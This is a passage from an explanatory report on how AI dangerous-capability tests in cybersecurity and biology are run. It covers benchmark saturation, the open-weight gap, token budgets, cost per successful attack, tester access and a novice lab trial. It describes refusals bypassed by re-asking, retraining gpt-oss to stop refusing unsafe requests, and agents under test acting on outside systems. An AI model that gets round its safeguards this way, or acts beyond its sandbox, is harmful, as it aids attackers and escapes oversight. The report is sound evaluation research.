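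Tests of software flaws are hard to maintain in a different way, because they need flaws the model has not seen. Publicly disclosed flaws, like the 20 in OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench, are easy to obtain. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39% on the rebuilt version. The new flaws may be harder, and Astra may have been trained on answers to the original ones. The two scores can't separate these effects, but either way the new version leaves room to measure improvement. That room will soon shrink, because later models may be trained on text about the 20 flaws.

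Unpublished flaws avoid this problem but cost much more. If each costs $50,000 to $100,000, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, or roughly $80,000 to $150,000 a month over a life of 13 months. To keep the flaws secret, a tester would also have to leave the software's maker uninformed, which leaves real users exposed. A government body whose purpose is security would find that hard to justify. Even then, another researcher could report the same flaw at any time and make it public.

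A simulated network with no planted attack route partly avoids the need to buy flaws, because the model has to find its own. Such a network is expensive to design, but AISI can reuse it with newer software, which would make solutions to the old version less useful to a model that had seen them.

The best models have also nearly exhausted other evaluators' older tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's hardened targets are still difficult for Astra, so those tests can measure some further progress. OpenAI also has ExploitGym, a harder relative of ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 42.4%. A model with double the current success rates would be close to saturating both ExploitGym and the rebuilt ExploitBench.

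### When attackers can download the capability

A solved range shows what the best closed models can do, and their developers can still monitor users or withdraw the models. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, no developer has that control over it, so AISI measures how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare.

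AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by matching an open-weight model with the closed model that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at about the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
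| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. The gap was wider on The Last Ones than on the short tasks, perhaps because open-weight models have more trouble sustaining a long attack. AISI has few ranges, so it treats the range result as weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older, so the 4-to-7-month figure describes the best open-weight model, not open-weight models in general.

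Safeguards did little to slow these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the cost of one with Opus, which would make up for some of the difference in ability.

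In July, AISI said it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. On 8 December, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5, which largely settled the question. The gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held while the closed models improved quickly, so open-weight models must have been improving at a similar pace.

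If the gap holds again, an open-weight model will reach GPT-6 Astra's level between January and April 2027, four to seven months after Astra's launch at the start of September. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, so organisations that waited for them had one to four months left to prepare. Those that acted in September, when OpenAI said Astra met its Critical threshold, had the full four to seven months.

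AISI also has reason to keep a range after the best closed models have solved it, because open-weight models lag behind them. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so in mid-2026 the range could still measure progress in the models that attackers can run without supervision. AISI can retire it once open-weight models also complete it reliably.

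## How much computing and effort a test should give the model

Some of the models' progress on AISI's ranges came from larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that the range was too hard for every model. Attackers set their own limits, so a tester has to decide how much computing and skilled help to allow.

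### What happened when testers raised the limit

Agent tests limit tokens, turns, time or money, because a model that is stuck could otherwise keep going indefinitely. Until recently the exact limit seldom changed the result much, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, and a higher limit mostly led to more failure.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports experiments that AISI ran with Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. A model can only take in so much text at once, so AISI's scaffold compressed the earlier history during each run, and Irregular did something similar.

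The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and older models benefited less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. A single run is cheap, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

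*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports large gains on AISI's ranges, where going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill for this. In a threat model, an unskilled attacker should therefore have a small token budget only if they are also short of money.

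AISI had enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to measure the rates precisely. It also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. Since the newer models gained more with the same type of scaffold, the model probably matters a good deal.

### What 100 million tokens would predict

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold, which is 4.6 doublings:

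log₂(50 / 2) = 4.6

The success rate has risen by 25 points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. With one more doubling, to 100 million tokens, the predicted success rate is about 35%. Getting to 40% would take about 180 million. Each further gain of 5.4 points takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because it reaches 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion. The real curve will bend before 400 billion tokens, but a tester who stopped at 50 million can't tell where. It will flatten if the remaining tasks need a skill the model lacks, and it could steepen if many tasks need slightly more tokens than the tester allowed.

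The mix of tasks affects the curve too. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Each increase in the budget brings slightly longer tasks within reach, which helps explain why the curve rises smoothly. If the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, the curve must flatten once models can solve it, even if more tokens would help them with longer tasks.

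In the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and showed how much the effect varies between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
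| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference on HealthBench, but on AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. If so, the cyber results are a poor guide to fields where an answer takes weeks to check.

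A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. Two models levelled off on The Last Ones within the budget: Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably could not get any further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether more computing still lets a model complete harder tasks.

### One long attempt or many short ones

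A tester could use 50 million tokens for one long attempt or for 25 attempts of 2 million each. With AISI's illustrative figures, the long attempt succeeds 30% of the time. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵), so the short attempts would be a much better use of the tokens.

But a 5% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. In that case, another 24 attempts would add nothing. Testers need the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

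McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. Success rose less on TerminalBench (66% to 72%), where an agent builds on its earlier work in the same environment, and on FrontierMath (63% to 65%). Newer models generally gained less from splitting than older ones.

They did not run this comparison on the cyber tasks. But an intrusion is more like TerminalBench than an exam, because the agent has to keep building on what it has already found. On a live network, failed attempts can also raise an alarm. For whole attacks, then, a few long attempts are probably a better test than many short ones.

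### What a success costs

An attacker who can retry may care more about the price of a success than about the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this as the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The expected cost of a success equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On one of Irregular's challenges, about misused cryptography, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each. That works out to only about $224 per success, so the low success rate alone could understate the risk. On another challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

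The second figure depends heavily on when the tester stopped the failed runs. Successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, while failed ones could continue for 1,000 steps. If every successful attempt cost at most $10, an attacker who stopped each attempt at $10 would pay only about $240 per success.

The figure may also rest on very few successes. One success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the count, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000. An estimate like this can show that some attackers could afford an attack, but it shouldn't decide a close case.

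Cost per success can help a tester choose a budget. Each success is expensive if the limit is very low, because hardly any attempts succeed, or very high, because much of the money is spent continuing attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found that on difficult tasks the cost per success fell and then rose again as the limit increased. AISI suggests looking for the limit where it is lowest.

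The table applies the method to AISI's illustrative model. It assumes that tokens cost $0.20 per million, an invented price, and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Token limit | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 4 million | 10% | $0.80 | $8 |
| 10 million | 17% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |
| 100 million | 35% | $20 | $57 |

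The cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds less than 10% of the time. That is a reasonable budget for estimating what a thrifty criminal would pay. A tester who wants to find the most a model can do should continue until the success curve flattens or the money runs out, because stopping at 3 million tokens would miss every task that takes 10 million or more.

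Irregular recommends cost per success mainly for attackers who try many targets and lose little when they fail. A spy service that wants one well-guarded network may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice, so its chance of succeeding early matters more than the price. Cost per success also cannot be calculated for a task the model has never solved. Irregular advises testers to report how much they spent before stopping, since failing after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failing after $2.

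### Better tools and human help

Tokens are the easiest thing to increase, but a better scaffold can improve results more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early example in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, in one benchmark. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Such large gains may be rarer now that developers train models to work as agents. AISI's two weeks of scaffold work on a later model added nearly 10 points, which is still about as much as two doublings of the token budget in AISI's illustration.

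Human guidance is harder to standardise. An expert might give a hint when the model is stuck, stop it from pursuing a bad idea or tell it whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. An attacker often gets this feedback from the target, because an exploit either gives access or fails. A fair test should therefore provide the feedback an attacker would get, and count any expert's time as part of the cost.

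Internet access also helps a model but carries risks. In summer 2026, agents under test acted on outside systems. AISI acknowledged in its *Incident Report* that it had not reconsidered its judgement on open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Extra training for a worst-case test

Testers can also retrain the model, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can do the same. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to try to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

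"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability.

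They then trained it in each field. For biology, they had it practise with a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors. For cybersecurity, they used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. The model could browse the web here too, so they blocked sites that contained the solutions.

Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it would not answer them. The retrained version beat the human experts' baseline on those questions but still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

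The cyber training achieved little. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. No model the researchers tested completed any of their simulated networks without hints.

The researchers also tried other ways of improving the model's performance, such as having it choose the best of several possible next actions. None added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That might be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but it would be very noisy on a live network.

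The retrained model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This was a demanding test, since few attackers have OpenAI's staff or training methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple scaffolds and small training sets, so a determined attacker might do better. They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models that had received no such training. This comparison overstated gpt-oss's danger relative to those models, which is a safer error before a release than understating it.

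The result will become outdated even though the model stays the same. OpenAI can't recall the weights, and an attacker in late 2026 can combine them with training data and scaffolds that did not exist in August 2025. Anyone who still relies on the original conclusion should repeat the test with current methods.

Attackers can sometimes make a model more capable with little computing power. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) considers an attacker with eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, who can divide that time between adapting an agent and running it. This was enough to significantly improve the agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles. Testers who assume that only wealthy attackers will modify a model are therefore likely to underestimate attackers with less money.

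### Do testers have to beat the attacker?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers must be at least as good as attackers at drawing out a model's abilities if they want to use a failed test as evidence of safety. A successful test proves that the model can do something, but a failed one may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

Testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are secret. Testers of a closed model have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to retrain the model. Those advantages disappear if somebody steals the weights. With an open-weight model, attackers start with nearly the same access as the testers.

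One view is that a test only has to match what a realistic attacker could do. Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this, because abilities that no person can draw out don't matter for misuse by people. OpenAI took a similar position in its gpt-oss model card, calling for tests of a "reasonable range" of feasible modifications. Irregular proposes basing the spending limit on the resources of the relevant attackers, with a buffer in case they have better tools or lower costs.

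The reply is sensible. If a model can break into an ordinary company's network only with $1 million of computing and a team of experts, it adds little to the danger, because anyone with those resources could hire human hackers instead. Delaying the model on those grounds would gain the developer very little safety.

It is hard to judge how much computing and effort is "realistic" because testers often don't know what resources attackers have. Most of their evidence comes from attackers who have been caught, and it takes months to reach public catalogues. Attackers' tools also tend to improve and get cheaper, so an outdated estimate of attackers' resources will usually be too low.

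A good compromise is to test well beyond the assumed attacker's means and report the results at several budgets. Readers worried about petty criminals can then use the low-budget results, and those worried about a government can use the high-budget ones, as McFadyen and colleagues also recommend. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, similarly leaves a safety margin in case someone steals or modifies a model in the months after testing. The developer admits that estimating these effects is very difficult. If testers can't match an attacker, the developer should not be reassured when the model fails a test, and should put more effort into protecting the weights.

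### How a dollar budget goes out of date

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest when a score is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Applied to Irregular's $965 attack, these rates give very different prices a year later:

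| Yearly fall in cost | Price after one year | Time until the attack costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | $205 | 18 months |
| 13-fold | $74 | 11 months |
| 75-fold | $13 | 6 months |

Suppose a developer assumes its attacker can spend $100. At the 13-fold rate, a test that finds the attack unaffordable today will be wrong in less than a year, even if the attacker's income and methods stay the same. The developer would need to spend $1,300 on the test to cover the whole year.

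Roodman and Bye studied mathematics, science and games, so their rate may not apply to hacking. Estimates also differ a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly cost reductions of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. The little evidence from cyber ranges fits a fast decline in cost. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the median run cost 61% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, and the two models came out within about three months of each other. Roodman and Bye's fastest rate is equivalent to a 66% fall each quarter.

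Irregular suggests rerunning tests regularly or publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can apply current prices. But a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same attack, so the token counts can also become outdated. Rerunning the test with the cheapest model that can carry out the attack would account for changes in both prices and token use.

### Why AISI also keeps a small budget

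AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task in its time-horizon series so that it can compare models over time, but this limit understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. In AISI's later analysis, the best models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

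Tokens also get cheaper, so a fixed number of them costs less each year. The series lets every model read and write the same amount of text, but that allowance represents an attacker with less money each year. The series is still useful for spotting a sudden change between models. Decisions about whether a model is dangerous should rest on the larger budgets, and AISI now tests frontier models at several.

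### What testers have time for

Outside testers often can't run the tests they want to. In July 2026, some told Axios they were getting days with a model before its release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

A cap on tokens per minute can restrict a test more than money does, as a rough calculation shows. The AISI set that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 short cyber tasks. Five attempts at each make 355 runs, which would cost about $3,550 at AISI's average of $10 per run. With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, they could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. Under a hypothetical cap of 1 million tokens a minute, that would take up to 12 days, or 37 days if three testers each ran the set and split the cap equally. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens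 per run, all three could finish in under two days. A tester with a week of access would be tempted to choose the lower limit, which is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks of access or less usually lack time to build a scaffold for the model, adapt their methods or repeat a failed test. Developers have reasons to refuse longer access, because it requires more supervision and may delay a release.

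Faults and changes in the service that provides the model can spoil a test, and the risk grows with the number and length of runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes faults that appear only after hours of running, and providers that switch to a weaker version of the model without telling the testers when their systems are overloaded. Developers also update models during the testing period, which can invalidate the results so far.

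*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. A tester who works only through the public interface may not know what scaffolds the developer's staff use, or how much more the model could do with them.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A developer could easily remove some of the problems by giving each tester a separate connection, a higher cap and a model version that doesn't change during the test. When testers still have to stop early, they should publish the token limit and the number of attempts, and say whether the success rate was still rising.

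## A biology laboratory trial, and updating tests where attacks are rare

Testing whether a model helps people do laboratory biology takes months, because participants have to learn manual skills and cells take time to grow. A cyber tester, by comparison, can put a model on a simulated network and see how far it gets with a week of access. The research group Active Site ran a large biology trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks.

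### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and blocked AI for the other 76. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, which might have blocked some of the questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups.

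Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

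### What the researchers found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If 6.6% is the right baseline, the true rate with AI could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing.

The secondary results suggest a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% for the AI group and 62.5% for the internet group, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

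Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who gets further in a task is counted again at each later step. They also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and probably didn't triple their chances of success.

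The uncertainty is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. With a baseline of 6.6%, the same kind of calculation shows that detecting a doubling would take roughly 350 people per group. The 153 participants together spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, so a trial with 700 would need more than 100,000 hours.

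Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people needed to see a technique more than read about it. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so telling novices to use it more might not have changed much.

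### Slow trials and fast question sets

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. About three quarters of that time passed after the laboratory work ended. Participants had mostly used models available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last few weeks. By December 2026 the evidence was about 18 months old. Someone who helped run the trial describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 (METR, 2026).

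At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the time horizon on software tasks would double five times in 18 months. Models can't practise on living cells as easily as on code, so their help with laboratory work may improve more slowly, though a single trial can't show how much more slowly.

It would be hard for a trial to keep up with new models even if its results were published immediately. Suppose Active Site had started another eight-week trial on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (the test report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The last session would have been in late October, after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and less than two weeks before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2.

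Question sets are much faster than a laboratory trial. A developer can run the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, on every new version of a model, since it consists of multiple-choice virology questions, some with images. But the leading models already outperformed experts on tests of this kind when the trial began, and novices who had those models still rarely finished the lab work. A question set measures what the model knows, but not whether a beginner asks the right question, notices a wrong answer or has steady hands.

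Studies of people working at a computer fall between question sets and laboratory trials. In one example, AISI studied non-experts writing plans for recovering a virus, and CSIS contrasts the large effect in that study with the result of the laboratory trial. In another, AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from 5% to 17%, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post. The post points out that most answers were still wrong, and that the results were noisiest on the one task that tested knowledge with both civilian and military uses. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both February 2026 trials, describes them as the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the debate in evidence.

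| Type of test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model's knowledge | Leaves out the user and the laboratory |
| Computer-based study | What people can plan or answer with AI | Leaves out the laboratory |
| Laboratory trial | What people can do with AI | Slow, expensive and imprecise |

The slow and fast tests would be more useful together. Researchers could run the same question sets on the models used in each laboratory trial to learn how scores relate to what novices can do in the laboratory. If the next trial's models scored 20 points higher and twice as many novices finished, a later 20-point rise would be a reason for concern even before another trial was run. The mid-2025 trial provides only one data point for this comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents it as a baseline for repeated measurements.

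Researchers could also save time by reusing the results of the internet-only group, which would halve the number of people they had to recruit. But new recruits may differ from the old ones, and the internet changes as AI-written answers spread. Counting completed steps, as Hong and colleagues did, is a safer way to save time because it gets more information from each participant.

### Why biology can't copy cyber practice

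Cyber testers can rebuild their threat models from observed attacks, including those by the accounts Anthropic banned. Biological attacks are so rare that test writers have almost no equivalent evidence. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass deaths with biological weapons and failed. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that an Army scientist had sent them. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Test writers can learn about motives and obstacles from these cases, but all of them predate chatbots.

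Governments can add classified intelligence. Most test writers can't see it, though, and outsiders can't check a threat model that depends on it.

That leaves a lot to expert judgement, which the trial gives an unusual chance to check. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core set. Both predictions were too high, the second by a factor of five. The trial's designers, by contrast, underestimated how well beginners could grow cells. They had expected this to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. A developer that had built a bottleneck test around growing cells would have been testing a stage that held back fewer people than expected.

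Evidence of attempted misuse is starting to appear. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report has about ten pages on biology, compared with 37 on cyber operations. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research intended to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users Anthropic blocked were scientists.

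A terrorist would be unlikely to write a grant application, and the applicants may have wanted only to do risky science, so the case can't count as an observed attack. It is still useful to people who write tests because it shows that trained people bring research-level requests to these models, which a trial with beginners doesn't cover.

Biology testers also can't safely rehearse the whole attack. AISI could build a fictional company and let a model break into it, whereas Hong and colleagues had to use a harmless virus and separate tasks. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. With each substitution, testers must also judge how closely the safe task resembles the dangerous one, and they have no steady supply of real attacks to check that judgement against.

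### Which attacker the test assumes

The risk a model adds depends on whether the attacker is a novice, a trained scientist or a state, because each starts with different resources. The choice of test therefore depends largely on which attacker evaluators have in mind.

| Assumed attacker | What a model might add | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Basic knowledge and step-by-step help | Laboratory trial with beginners |
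| Trained scientist | Knowledge from neighbouring fields, faster work | Non-specialists with AI compared with specialists |
| State programme | New ideas, or a substitute for a few rare experts | Design tasks compared with the best human experts |

The trial tested beginners, so its result is weak evidence about how much a chatbot would help scientists or states. A scientist can notice a wrong answer that a beginner would follow, and already has the manual skills the beginners lacked. A state can hire people who know the basics, so a chatbot that explains them adds little.

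People disagree about whether developers should worry more about novices or scientists. There are far more novices, but scientists are much more likely to succeed without AI, so a smaller percentage increase in their chances can add as much danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 novices and 50 scientists want to cause a disaster. AI raises each novice's chance of success from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, and each scientist's from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The expected number of successes rises by 0.02 among the novices (10,000 × 0.000002) and by 0.025 among the scientists (50 × 0.0005). In this example, a 50% improvement for scientists adds slightly more danger than a tripling for novices.

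### How agents and design tools date the test

Hong and colleagues mostly measured how well a beginner could get help from a general-purpose chatbot. They warn against treating the result as a worst case or applying it to models with extra tools. Newer systems specialised in biology, such as Biomni Lab, make fewer errors when analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory instructions. An agent could also check its own work before showing it to the user. Both improvements would help with the DNA task, where 2025 chatbots often misled people.

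Better tools could also reduce the need for manual skill. A model that watched through a camera and corrected a beginner's technique would provide some of the help that participants looked for on YouTube. If automated equipment did the work, the beginner's technique would hardly matter. A trial that still made everyone work by hand would then measure an obstacle that attackers could avoid, much as a phishing test does once an agent can run the whole intrusion.

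A test in which novices follow a known process would not detect progress in biological design tools, which propose new genetic sequences or proteins. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, specially adapted models and a lot of laboratory screening, so it does not show that a beginner could do the same. But test writers who can't observe attacks could use such legitimate research as an early warning that a threat model needs revision.

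### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon of this kind. A trained scientist working alone doesn't fit neatly into either description.

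Anthropic has also revised the CB-2 threshold, a change listed in its *Risk Report* (2026). ConductAtlas, a governance research site, quotes Anthropic as saying that the new wording only clarified the old, and that its reasons for clearing earlier models would still apply.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The decision about Opus 5.5 therefore relies partly on the tests of Mythos 5.1.

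Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert had yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also reported that the model showed poor strategic judgement, had few original ideas and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, which fits the difficulties novices had in the laboratory trial.

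In another, less reassuring exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams the result is no more than suggestive, but replacing specialists is close to what CB-2 describes.

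The evidence for CB-1 is different, because Anthropic admits it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached that threshold. It treats its strongest models as though they have, and applies safeguards accordingly. This is a sensible answer to slow testing, because a developer that already assumes the danger can test its safeguards instead of running a new eight-week trial before every release. Some of the burden falls on legitimate researchers, since Anthropic offers the version with fewer biology restrictions only to organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The approach also fails for open-weight models.

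### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

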